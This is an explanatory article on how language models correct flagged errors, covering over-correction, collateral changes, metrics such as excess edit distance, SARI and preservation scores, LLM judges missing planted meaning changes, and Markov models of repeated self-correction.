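# Minimal-edit correction: how language models fix flagged errors without changing the rest of a text

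## What it means to correct a text with minimal edits

Minimal-edit correction means fixing a known error in a text and leaving the rest unchanged. A copyeditor who finds a wrong date in an otherwise sound chapter changes only the date. A large language model given the same task often fixes the date but also rewrites other sentences, improving some and changing what others claim. People encounter this when they ask a model to fix an essay, a translation, a scanned document or a piece of code. It matters much more in systems that check and correct text automatically over several rounds, where a person may never see the intermediate versions.

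Correction is the narrow case of revision in which someone or something has already identified what is wrong. Authors also revise to reorganise and polish, and *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys the literature on why authors revise.

Minimal-edit correction is older than today's language models. Researchers on grammatical error correction, the automatic repair of faulty sentences (mostly by language learners), have long divided their field into two branches. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) describes the minimal-edit branch as making only the changes that grammar requires, and the fluency-edit branch as editing until the text reads like a native speaker's. Translation research has a similar task called automatic post-editing, in which one program repairs the output of another. *Automated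 Postediting of Documents* (Knight and Chander, 1994) presented a post-editor that only chose between "the" and "a" or "an" in English text. According to *A review of the state-of-the-art in automatic post-editing* (do Carmo, Shterionov and colleagues, 2020), all seven systems in the field's first shared competition, in 2015, over-corrected and none improved on the baseline; the systems that made the fewest edits were the most precise. A decade later, *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin* (Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya, 2025) was still addressing over-correction. Loops in which a language model criticises and revises its own output date from about 2023.

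### One wrong date, three revisions

Here is an invented paragraph from a local history:

> The road bridge at Carrow opened in 1934. It replaced a ferry that stopped running whenever the river froze. The town paid for the bridge with a toll of one penny a crossing, which the carters hated.

This is the *draft*, the text as it stands before a revision. A *verifier* is anything that examines a draft and reports problems, such as a program, a test suite, a model, or a person who can check the county archive. Suppose the verifier reports that the opening year is wrong and that the archive gives 1932. That report is the *flagged issue*. It includes both the location of the error and the right answer, but many verifiers provide less. "This paragraph contains a factual error" is also a flagged issue.

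The model uses the report to revise the draft, and the verifier checks the revision. If the verifier finds errors, the revision becomes the new draft and the cycle repeats until a check passes or the system reaches its limit on rounds. This cycle is called a *revision loop*.

One possible revision changes a single digit:

> The road bridge at Carrow opened in 1932. It replaced a ferry that stopped running whenever the river froze. The town paid for the bridge with a toll of one penny a crossing, which the carters hated.

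That is the *minimal edit*, the smallest change that resolves the flagged issue. Another revision gets the year right as well:

> The Carrow road bridge opened in 1932, replacing an unreliable ferry that often shut down in winter. A modest penny toll financed its construction and was unpopular with local carters.

The second check passes this version too, because the verifier had flagged only the year. But the model has changed more than the flagged issue required, which is *over-correction* (papers on code call it over-editing). Each alteration to text that was not flagged and did not need to change is a *collateral change*. Some collateral changes alter the meaning. Here, the claim that the ferry stops when the river freezes has become a claim that it often shuts down in winter, which may be false. Grammar researchers use the term over-correction in much the same sense. *Edit-level Majority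 Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) applies it to models that alter grammatical text to make it more fluent, and reports that they still do this when given carefully designed prompts with worked examples.

If the draft also included the sentence "The council abolished the toll in 1944, ten years after the opening," changing only 1934 to 1932 would make the paragraph contradict itself, since 1932 to 1944 is twelve years. The minimal edit therefore also changes "ten" to "twelve". This is a *dependent change*, one that a correction makes necessary elsewhere in the text. The one-digit revision, which was right for the shorter draft, is an *under-correction* here because it leaves a real flagged issue partly unfixed. (Leaving 1934 in place would be a plainer example.) "Touch only the flagged words" is a poor definition of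 minimal editing because, taken literally, it forbids changing "ten" to "twelve".

The remaining failure is a *false correction*, a change to correct text because the verifier wrongly flagged it. If the verifier uses the record of some other crossing and reports that the Carrow ferry ran all year round, a compliant model will replace a true sentence with a false one. Systems that both find and fix errors can do this on a large scale. In *CLFEC* (2026), a benchmark of linguistic and factual errors in Chinese professional writing, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 with one retrieval-based method made 1.154 edits per hundred characters on passages that contained no errors. The passages that mixed both kinds of error needed the most editing, but their reference corrections made only 0.72 edits per hundred characters.

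### Where the feedback comes from

Feedback is *self-generated* when the model that revises the draft also produces the list of problems. It is *external* when the list comes from anything else, such as a test run, a search result, a person or a different model. The standard example of the self-generated kind is the procedure that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Self-Refine*. A single model $M$ takes a task $x$ and writes a first output $y_0$. It then alternates between two steps:

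$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

The sign $\|$ means joining texts end to end, and each $p$ is an instruction with a few examples. In the first step, the model criticises its current output. In the second, it writes a new output based on all the outputs and criticisms so far. The loop ends when a criticism contains a stop signal or, in these experiments, after four rounds.

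The second line doesn't require $y_{t+1}$ to be close to $y_t$. The model produces a *full rewrite*, generating the entire text again, including the parts it should keep. *Preservation* (how much of the draft's wording, structure or meaning survives) therefore depends on how faithfully the model copies. This hardly mattered for most of the tasks in that study, such as making a dull reply more engaging or slow code faster, where large changes are welcome.

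The gains depended on the feedback. Across seven tasks the procedure raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average, but on mathematics problems GPT-3.5 gained nothing and GPT-4 gained 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the criticism step, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. When an external source indicated that an answer was wrong, the gain rose above five points. Specific feedback also helped more than generic feedback. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none.

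Later work mostly agrees. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and identified generating feedback as the bottleneck. They found no convincing case of a model improving its answers through prompted self-criticism alone, outside a few tasks unusually well suited to it, but correction with reliable external feedback worked. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, cites earlier findings that unaided self-correction can lead a model to abandon correct answers, and that telling a model where an error is helps the model fix it. However, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) notes that gains from external feedback do not show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

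It is unclear how far the negative results apply to current models. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, interpret them as findings about particular models, prompts and tasks, which seems right given how many date from the GPT-4 period. Some errors can't be fixed by a stronger model alone because the text lacks the necessary information. For example, the year 1932 can't be worked out from the Carrow paragraph, so someone has to find it in the archive.

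### Why the size of the edit matters

A reviewer can check the one-digit revision in a few seconds, because there is only one change to compare with the archive. To check the rewritten version, the reviewer has to compare every sentence with the original and decide whether "often shut down during the winter months" is close enough to the wording it replaced.

The burden of unnecessary edits is easy to see in code, because the smallest correct fix is often known. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a function with an off-by-one error that can be repaired by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversion, handling of missing values and resampling. Both versions pass the same five tests, so automatic testing doesn't distinguish them, but a reviewer has to read 60 new lines. To test whether edit size matters to reviewers,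 Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs without revealing their origin. They measured each repair's excess edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions the model made minus the number in the known smallest fix. Where the developers reached a decision, the majority found the repair with less excess easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. This agreement is very high, though the panel was small and the study covered only code.

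A small edit also keeps earlier checking valid. Suppose a fact-checker has already confirmed the sentences about the ferry and the toll. The one-digit revision leaves those sentences unchanged, so both confirmations still hold, but after the rewrite someone must check them again or trust that no errors slipped in. A correction loop makes this worse, because every round that rewrites correct sentences can introduce new errors and gives the verifier more to check. If the verifier tests only some properties of the text, it will miss errors in the others. Staruch and colleagues note that the standard minimal-edit benchmarks for grammar correction similarly treat a wrong change as worse than a missed error.

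A minimal edit should also preserve what the author meant. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a student essay on self-driving cars. The student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America is not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku was told to fix surface errors without changing the content, but it returned "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion without the "perhaps", so the student's reason now counts against the conclusion it was meant to support. Both versions are grammatical, so a grammar checker would accept either.

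### The case for rewriting

Some researchers make a reasonable case that corrections should make a text fluent, not just grammatical. In *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction* (2016), Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues discussed a learner's sentence, "From this scope, social media has shorten our distance." The minimal edit changes "shorten" to "shortened", but the sentence still sounds unnatural. A fluent version reads "From this perspective, social media has shortened the distance between us." They found that native speakers prefer fluent rewrites to corrections that only fix grammar, and they urged the field to aim for fluency. *JFLEG* (2017) then provided 1,511 sentences, each with four human rewrites for fluency, because minimal corrections can be grammatical but still awkward. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), Ryu, Jo and colleagues argue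 that scoring has a similar problem, because measures that reward overlap with a reference correction give good rewrites lower scores when they differ from it.

A draft can also be too poor to fix with small edits. According to Knight and Chander, correcting a machine translation is worthwhile only if it takes less time than translating from scratch. And restricting a model to small edits can produce bad corrections. In *Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026), a study of errors in scanned text, Qwen3-8B received the exact location of every error and wrote a replacement for each one. The result was worse than the uncorrected scan, with an error score of 0.0562 against 0.0275. When the same model rewrote the whole passage, undoing every change that did not touch a real error improved the result. So a model may work best when it can rewrite freely, even if the system keeps only a few of its changes.

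Much of this is right for the cases it describes. When the fault runs through a whole sentence, as it does in much learner English, making the smallest grammatical change is a poor goal. But a preference for fluent sentences doesn't account for the work of checking that the meaning is unchanged. Sakaguchi and colleagues had a second expert check each expert correction for this. Crowd workers with the same freedom to rewrite made about seven changes per sentence, compared with the experts' four, and one of them turned a remark about having a disease into one about "a genetic predisposition to disease". The Carrow draft has one wrong year in otherwise sound prose, so a model that rewrites it risks changing the meaning for a benefit that nobody requested.

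It is less clear why models change more than they need to. They may take the request as an invitation to improve the text, their training may favour fluent prose, or the verifier may flag errors that aren't there. Models may also make extra changes because they have to output the whole text again, or because their rewards depend on a correct result and not on the size of the edit.

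## How edit size and preservation are measured

To find out why models change too much, researchers need to measure how much a revision changed and, if possible, how much of that change was necessary. Scoring the revision's similarity to a correct version of the text works badly for corrections, because the draft was already nearly identical to the correct version. The Carrow paragraph, for example, has 37 words. Suppose a model leaves the wrong year in place and changes "penny" to "shilling". Its revision differs from the correct version in two words, so 35 of 37 words match and the similarity is 0.95, compared with 0.97 for the untouched draft.

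The problem gets worse as texts get longer. In *Excision Score*, Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025) show that if an edit stays the same length while the surrounding text grows, the similarity approaches 1, the maximum, even when the edit is completely wrong. The same happens with BLEU and ROUGE, common measures that count the short word sequences (n-grams) two texts share. They note that on one benchmark for updating outdated facts, copying the source unchanged scores 77.4 out of 100 on ROUGE, so a measure for corrections has to score the changes themselves.

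### Distance from the draft

The simplest such measure is the edit distance between the draft and the revision, usually divided by length:

$$d(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{Lev}(X,Y)}{\max(|X|,|Y|)}$$

Lev is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and $|X|$ is the length of $X$ in tokens (words in prose; names, operators and punctuation marks in code). Identical texts have a distance of 0, and a complete replacement has a distance of 1.

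A correct fix also has a distance above zero, so this number alone doesn't separate necessary changes from collateral ones. Zhu and colleagues could separate them because they planted the bugs in their test programs and knew what would reverse them. For a draft $C$, a known ("gold") correction $G$ and a model's revision $M$, they define the excess edit distance as

$$E(M)=d(M,C)-d(G,C)$$

If a draft has 40 tokens and one is wrong, the gold correction has a distance of 1/40, or 0.025. An editor who replaces only the wrong token also scores 0.025, so the excess is 0. An editor who replaces 13 tokens scores 13/40, or 0.325, so the excess is 0.30. In a 400-token draft, the same 13 replacements would give an excess of only 0.03, although a reviewer would have just as many changes to read. Scores are therefore comparable only between drafts of similar length. The functions in this study are short,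 averaging about 110 tokens, and half of the gold corrections change a single token.

A model that returns the faulty draft unchanged scores better on this measure than a perfect fix, with a distance of 0 and a slightly negative excess. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure edit size only on repairs that pass the tests. A weak model's average then covers only the few bugs it fixed, so edit size means little without the pass rate. A correct repair can also have negative excess, because reversing the planted bug is not always the shortest fix. One model that Zhu and colleagues trained on minimal repairs changed fewer tokens than the gold correction in 21.3% of its correct repairs of unfamiliar bug types. They also strip comments before measuring, so a model could fix the bug, rewrite every comment in the function and still have an excess of zero.

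There is good evidence that distance from the draft reflects what reviewers care about. When three developers annotated the 100 pairs of repairs described earlier, the majority, when there was one, preferred the repair with less excess in well over 90% of cases. Cohen's kappa for this agreement, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90 for ease of review and 0.94 for faithfulness to the original. Individual annotators agreed with one another less often, 84.0% of the time on ease of review and 92.3% on faithfulness, partly because a majority vote smooths out individual disagreement and leaves out undecided pairs. The annotators were acquaintances of the researchers, but the blinding limits how much that could matter.

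Both repairs in a pair started from the same draft and had the same gold correction, so the subtracted term cancels when they are compared. The annotators' choices therefore confirm only that people prefer the repair closer to the draft. Zhu and colleagues tested separately whether a large excess means needless editing. One annotator read 100 working repairs with high excess and found needless edits in 79, a valid alternative fix in 17 and no clear answer in 4. Needless edits thus appeared in 82.3% of the 96 clear cases (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%). High excess is a good warning sign of over-correction, but it also flags some valid alternative fixes.

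Code allows a further measure, because a short patch can still make a program harder to follow. Cognitive complexity is a score that rises with every branch and loop, and rises faster when they are nested. An extra "if" adds 1 at the top level of a function and 2 inside a loop. The added complexity of a repair is

$$\Delta CC = CC(M)-CC(G)$$

This score catches needless checks and special cases, but it misses renamed variables and rewritten straight-line code because they add nothing to it. Excluding pairs with equal scores, the annotators' majority agreed with it in 72.7% of cases on ease of review and 69.2% on faithfulness. It is therefore useful alongside edit distance but a poor replacement for it.

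Zhu and colleagues also tried CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU for programs, and decided against it. In two of their examples, both models fixed the bugs, but o4-mini also renamed some nearby variables and GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. Edit distance was smaller for o4-mini, but GPT-4.1 had the better CodeBLEU score, because each renamed variable breaks several n-grams while a rewritten statement can leave long stretches on either side intact.

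### Counting right and wrong edits

Research on grammar correction usually counts edits. A program aligns the draft with the model's revision, extracts each change, and checks it against the changes a human corrector made. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's edits that were right, and recall $R$ is the share of the needed edits that the model made. The usual way to combine them is

$$F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,P\,R}{0.25\,P+R}$$

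The 0.5 in F0.5 means that precision counts for more than recall, which matches the field's view that a wrong change is worse than a missed error. Suppose a text has two errors. An editor who fixes one and changes nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F0.5 of 0.83. An editor who fixes both but makes three wrong changes has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, for an F0.5 of 0.45. If precision and recall counted equally, the scores would be 0.67 and 0.57, so much of the gap comes from the weighting.

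Edit-based scores such as $F_{0.5}$ depend on a human reference. A model that fixes an error in a valid way the human corrector didn't choose is penalized twice, once for a wrong edit and once for a missed error. These scores also ignore the size of edits, so a changed comma and a rewritten phrase can count the same. Researchers therefore often report other measures too. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) compares edited texts with a human minimal-edit reference using both $F_{0.5}$ and word error rate (the word-level edit distance divided by the reference's length). GPT-4o could identify the writer's native language from unedited English with 88.9% accuracy. Its accuracy fell as word error rate rose and $F_{0.5}$ dropped, so in this case both measures tracked the loss of traces of the writer's native language.

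With code, tests can take over part of the reference's job. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) scores programs with $k$ planted bugs. For each bug $i$, it builds a program $\hat C_i$ that contains the model's edits for that bug and the known fixes for all the others, and then runs the tests. $F(\hat C_i)$ is 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. With $|E_i|$ for the number of lines in the known fix and $|\hat E|$ for the number of lines the model edited in total,

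$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|\hat E|}\sum_{i=1}^{k}F(\hat C_i)\,|E_i| \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}F(\hat C_i)$$

If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both but edits ten lines, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.2. Fixes are judged by tests, so an alternative fix can pass even if it would not match a reference text. The benchmark also allows slightly longer fixes. With a tolerance of two extra lines per bug, a repair that needs three lines earns credit for all three, and the precision in this example rises to 0.4. The scores depend on the quality of the tests, although the benchmark's reported rate of wrong patches that pass them is only 1.85%. A more serious limitation is the assumption that fixing one bug never changes what another needs, which leaves the formula with no good way to handle dependent changes between distant parts of a program.

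Text simplification, the task of rewriting text in plainer language, contributed a measure called SARI, which researchers now use for many kinds of editing. It compares the draft, the revision and one or more human references, and averages three scores over n-grams:

$$\mathrm{SARI}=\tfrac{1}{3}\left(F_{\text{add}}+F_{\text{keep}}+P_{\text{delete}}\right)$$

$F_{\text{add}}$ and $F_{\text{keep}}$ weigh precision and recall equally for the n-grams that the revision adds and keeps. $P_{\text{delete}}$ is the precision of its deletions. If the reference changes only 1934 to 1932, a model that makes only that change gets full credit on all three. A model that copies the draft earns credit only for keeping, so it scores at most about a third of the maximum. *EDITEVAL* (Dwivedi-Yu, Schick and colleagues, 2024) found this across ten datasets, where unchanged copies scored between 21 and 34 out of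 100.

SARI avoids rewarding systems for leaving text unchanged, but it penalizes unchanged text too heavily. *LENS* (2022) used SARI to compare unchanged copies with copies that a program had damaged by dropping 10% of the words, scrambling 5% of them or putting a full stop in the middle of the sentence. The damaged copies scored higher. SARI also gives lower scores to good wording that differs from the reference. *ASSET* (2020) concludes that SARI may not suit outputs that combine several kinds of rewriting. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that a popular implementation of SARI gives significantly different scores from the original for some passages, and that only the original has been shown to correlate with human judgments.

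The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues scored eight models and an unchanged copy of the input on one set of fluency corrections, using both SARI and GLEU, a variant of BLEU for grammar correction. The copy had the best GLEU score, 86.0, but its SARI score of 32.3 was behind six of the eight models and far below the best model's 52.1. Tuning a corrector on GLEU alone would have favored leaving the text unchanged.

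Gruzinov and colleagues designed the Excision Score to avoid these problems. It aligns the draft, the reference and the revision, removes the text that all three share, and compares the rest. They argue that a good measure should take the draft into account, reward edits that match the reference, penalise edits that don't, ignore shared text, and accept harmless variations such as moving a function to another valid place. On a set of code repairs, the Excision Score's correlation with passing the tests was 12% higher than SARI's and more than 21% higher than BLEU's. When they padded the programs with more shared text, these advantages grew to 20% and more than 30%. Like SARI, it needs a reference, so it can't be used on a draft that nobody has corrected yet.

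### Preservation without a reference

In a working revision loop, there is usually no gold correction to compare with. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, a system that revises text to agree with evidence from the web, needed measures that use only the draft $x$, the revision $y$ and the evidence $A$. Their preservation score is

$$\mathrm{Pres}_{\text{Lev}}(x,y)=\max\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Lev}(x,y)}{\text{length}(x)},\;0\right)$$

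The formula counts edits in characters. The Carrow paragraph has 199 characters, so changing 1934 to 1932, a one-character edit, gives a preservation of 0.995. If a revision adds more text than the draft contained, the number of edits divided by the draft's length can exceed 1, and the formula then returns 0.

Changing "hated" to "loved" in the last sentence takes only three substitutions and gives 0.985, although the carters now love the toll. Gao and colleagues therefore also asked people whether each revision preserved the original intent. $\mathrm{Pres}_{\text{intent}}$ is 1 if it did so completely and 0 otherwise, and the combined score is the product:

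$$\mathrm{Pres}_{\text{comb}}=\mathrm{Pres}_{\text{intent}}\cdot\mathrm{Pres}_{\text{Lev}}$$

Preservation has to be read together with a measure of whether the correction worked. In this case that is attribution, the share of sentences in the revision that the evidence fully supports. Attribution alone is easy to game, since an editor could replace the whole draft with a retrieved document, which of course supports itself. Gao and colleagues combine the two scores with the harmonic mean, which is low when either part is low:

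$$F1_{AP}=\frac{2\cdot\mathrm{Attr}\cdot\mathrm{Pres}}{\mathrm{Attr}+\mathrm{Pres}}$$

The harmonic mean of attribution and preservation gives the copied document a score close to 0, but an editor that changes nothing can still score fairly well. If the evidence supports 40% of a draft's sentences, returning the draft untouched gives an attribution of 0.4, a preservation of 1 and a harmonic mean of 0.57. An editor that raises attribution to 0.5 and preserves 0.6 of the text scores only 0.55. The formula also penalizes necessary edits, because without a gold correction they can't be measured and subtracted. A draft with many errors will have a lower preservation score than a draft with one, even if an ideal editor corrects both. Attribution measures agreement with a source, which may itself be wrong.

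### Improvement per edit

Another approach is to divide the improvement by the amount of editing. The organisers of WMT (2025), the annual conference on machine translation, used such a ratio in a competition to correct translations "with as few changes as possible". They measured the amount of editing with translation edit rate (TER), which is a word-level edit distance divided by the length of the text it is compared with. Unlike Levenshtein distance, TER counts moving a block of words as one edit, so moving a clause doesn't cost as much as deleting and retyping it. For quality they used COMET, a neural model trained on human ratings of translations:

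$$\text{gain-to-edit ratio}=\frac{\mathrm{COMET}(\text{source},\text{corrected})-\mathrm{COMET}(\text{source},\text{original})}{\mathrm{TER}(\text{original},\text{corrected})}$$

If two systems each raise quality by 0.02, one with an edit rate of 0.10 and the other with 0.50, their ratios of quality change to edit rate are 0.20 and 0.04, which correctly favours the smaller edit. If both systems instead lower quality by 0.02, the ratios are −0.20 and −0.04, so the system that changed five times as much text for the same harm scores better. For a system that changes nothing, which the organisers planned to include as a baseline, the ratio is zero divided by zero.

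*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two versions of one team's system, one that only corrected errors and one that improved fluency. The error-only version lowered quality by 0.006 on average and had a gain-to-edit ratio of −0.025. The fluency version lowered quality more, by 0.010, but had a slightly better ratio of −0.024. When the gain is negative, it is safer to report the loss and the edit rate separately.

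The gain in the numerator can also be misleading. *Can QE-informed (Re)Translation lead to Error Correction?* (Padmanabhan, 2025) describes the winning entry, which translated each sentence afresh with several models and kept whichever version, new or original, a COMET model rated highest. The organisers scored entries with the same COMET model, so the measured gain could hardly have been negative. The ratios are also hard to compare between papers. Padmanabhan and the organisers both report a gain of 0.020 for this entry, but Padmanabhan gives its ratio as 0.0006 and the organisers as 0.016, so they must have calculated the edit rate differently.

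### Small edits that change the meaning

On average, heavier editing does more damage to meaning. *ASSET* found a strong negative correlation between edit distance and people's ratings of how well a simplified sentence kept its meaning. But edit distance is a poor guide to the effect of a particular edit, as the example of the carters who "loved" the toll shows. BERTScore, a common remedy, compares words by the numerical representations a language model gives them, so that synonyms count as similar. Gruzinov and colleagues note that such measures are unreliable for negation and specialist terms, where one word can matter most. The other remedy is to ask a language model whether the meaning has changed.

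*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) uses a procedure called Semantic Audit to test how far such judges can be trusted. The procedure takes passages of 47 to 262 words on 80 topics and makes one small change in each passage. In 40 passages the change affects modality (for example, "may" becomes "will"), in 29 it affects frequency or quantity ("some streams" becomes "all streams"), and in 11 it affects precision ("roughly 1.5 percent" becomes "exactly 1.5 percent"). Changing one word in a passage of this length gives a normalised edit distance of at most about 0.02, but each change commits the author to a stronger or different claim.

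Four models then judged each changed passage against the original in three conditions. In the first, the planted change was the only difference. In the second, Gemma 4 31B had reworded the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. In the third, the judges saw the same rewrites along with a checklist covering changes in certainty, frequency, scope, negation and cause. Every approval was an error, because every passage contained a planted change.

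| Judge | Planted change only | Rest of passage rewritten | Same rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Among topics with a usable answer in both conditions, rewriting the surrounding prose raised false approvals by 23.3 (GLM) to 60.0 (DeepSeek) percentage points. No judge approved a change made alone but rejected it in the rewrite. The checklist lowered false approvals by 24.0 to 76.0 points. Only three of the eight comparisons met all of Kaliutau's preset standards for completeness and control answers, but every effect kept its direction whatever the missing answers were assumed to be.

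The judges sometimes noticed the change and approved the passage anyway. One passage began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding", and the planted edit turned "often" into "always". DeepSeek rejected the edit on its own but approved the rewritten passage, describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" that left the overall meaning intact. With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite. Under the basic instruction, the judges only had to decide whether the passage preserved the meaning, so the checklist worked partly by defining how strict they should be.

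The result is also harder to interpret because a check of 24 rewrites found a possible further change of meaning in 20 of them. Most of these changes should have given the judges more reason to reject the rewrite, but in one case the next sentence supplied an exception to "always", which made approval easier to defend. The study doesn't show how often the checklist would reject a sound paraphrase, because the acceptable versions it included differed from the original only by a heading. GLM with the checklist accepted only 69 of those 77 versions, which suggests that some of its strictness leads to wrong rejections. Kaliutau also chose passages where a small change would clearly matter, so the rates don't apply to ordinary editing.

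The comparison between the first two columns matters most for revision loops. Three of the four judges caught most or all of the planted changes when the rest of the passage was untouched, and all four did much worse when it was reworded. A small edit can still be harmful, but an automatic check is more likely to catch it if the model has left everything else alone.

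## Mathematical models of repeated correction

A round of revision can repair some texts and damage others, so its value depends on the balance between the two. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) describes this balance with a deliberately crude model in which every answer is either correct or incorrect. In each round, the reviser fixes a share of the incorrect answers, the *error correction rate* (ECR), and breaks a share of the correct ones, the *error introduction rate* (EIR). An answer's next state depends only on its present state, so this is a two-state Markov model.

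### When another round helps

Let $\mathrm{Acc}_t$ be the share of answers that are correct after $t$ rounds. The correct answers one round later are the ones that survived plus the ones the reviser fixed:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{t+1}=\mathrm{Acc}_t(1-\mathrm{EIR})+(1-\mathrm{Acc}_t)\,\mathrm{ECR}$$

Subtracting $\mathrm{Acc}_t$ from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{t+1}-\mathrm{Acc}_t=(1-\mathrm{Acc}_t)\,\mathrm{ECR}-\mathrm{Acc}_t\,\mathrm{EIR}$$

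This is positive, and the round is worth running, only if

$$\frac{\mathrm{ECR}}{\mathrm{EIR}}>\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_t}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_t}$$

Suppose 80 of 100 drafts are correct and the reviser fixes 6 of the 20 incorrect ones, an ECR of 0.30. If it also breaks 4 of the correct drafts, an EIR of 0.05, accuracy rises to 82%. If it breaks 8, an EIR of 0.10, accuracy falls to 78%. Accuracy rises only when ECR/EIR exceeds the ratio of correct to incorrect drafts, which is 4 here. ECR/EIR is 6 in the first case and 3 in the second.

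If the rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy settles where gains and losses cancel:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\infty=\frac{\mathrm{ECR}}{\mathrm{ECR}+\mathrm{EIR}}$$

That is about 86% in the first case and 75% in the second. The starting accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so the same loop moves good and bad drafts towards the same level. A loop that settles at 75% improves drafts that start at 50% accuracy but worsens those that start at 80%. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the final level by $1-\mathrm{ECR}-\mathrm{EIR}$, so most of the change happens in the early rounds. After five rounds, the two examples are at 85.1% and 75.4%.

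The condition also explains why better drafts need a more restrained reviser. With an ECR of 0.30, the reviser can break up to 7.5% of correct drafts without lowering overall accuracy when initial accuracy is 80%, but only 1.6% at 95% and 0.3% at 99%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect, because when few drafts are wrong, the reviser has few to fix and many it could break. The errors left in good drafts may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, which rechecking often catches, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. A stronger writer can therefore have a lower ECR as well as a higher accuracy, and both lower the tolerable EIR.

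### How well the rates predict

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already derived the same recursion, using different terms, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They measured the rates of eight models in a single round by asking each question again. They then used those rates to predict accuracy over five rounds on eight datasets. The predicted curves fitted closely, and accuracy approached the predicted ceiling without passing it. If a perfect verifier protects every correct answer, the EIR is zero and the formula predicts that accuracy will rise towards 100%. However, these tests used no external feedback, and most of the models were small.

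In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) independently arrived at the same accounting and break-even condition, and asked how far measured rates carry over to new tasks. Reitich's audit compares each answer before and after one specified step, because overall accuracy doesn't show how many answers were fixed and how many were broken. For example, Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. Those totals are consistent with fixing none of its nine errors and breaking eight correct answers, or with fixing all nine and breaking 17.

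In the correction step of Reitich's main experiment, one model solved an arithmetic problem again after reading another model's solution. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. ECR and EIR therefore depend on the combination of model, task and information supplied.

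Within such an arrangement, the rates predict accuracy fairly well. Reitich measured them on two sets of generated problems and used them to predict accuracy on a third. For the reversed pairing, a single pair of rates predicted overall accuracy with an average error of 0.8 percentage points. The prediction failed when the mix of problems changed. On problems that all had the same depth of nested arithmetic, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each depth only reduced it to 3.8. Real tasks are rarely labelled by depth. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, question length barely helped identify where revision would be useful.

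Reitich's results on code are more worrying for anyone revising sound text. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and 28 of them then failed (an EIR of 7.8%). When the prompt also included material that Mistral had written for the same task, 100 failed (28.0%). The programs, core instruction and tests were the same in both conditions, so the extra context caused the additional failures. The experiment included no faulty programs, so it can't show whether that context would have helped fix them.

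### Measured rates

In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) had five models answer college-level materials science questions, look for problems in their answers and then revise them. The revisions improved 233 answers and worsened 342. The published accuracies imply about 3,450 correct and 1,670 incorrect first answers, so the ECR was roughly 14% and the EIR roughly 10%. The ratio of ECR to EIR was therefore 1.4, but at 67% accuracy it had to be above 2 for revision to raise accuracy. If those rates held, further rounds would lower accuracy towards 58%. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, by 2.6% against 1.1% on hard ones, as expected if the easy questions had more correct answers that revision could make wrong.

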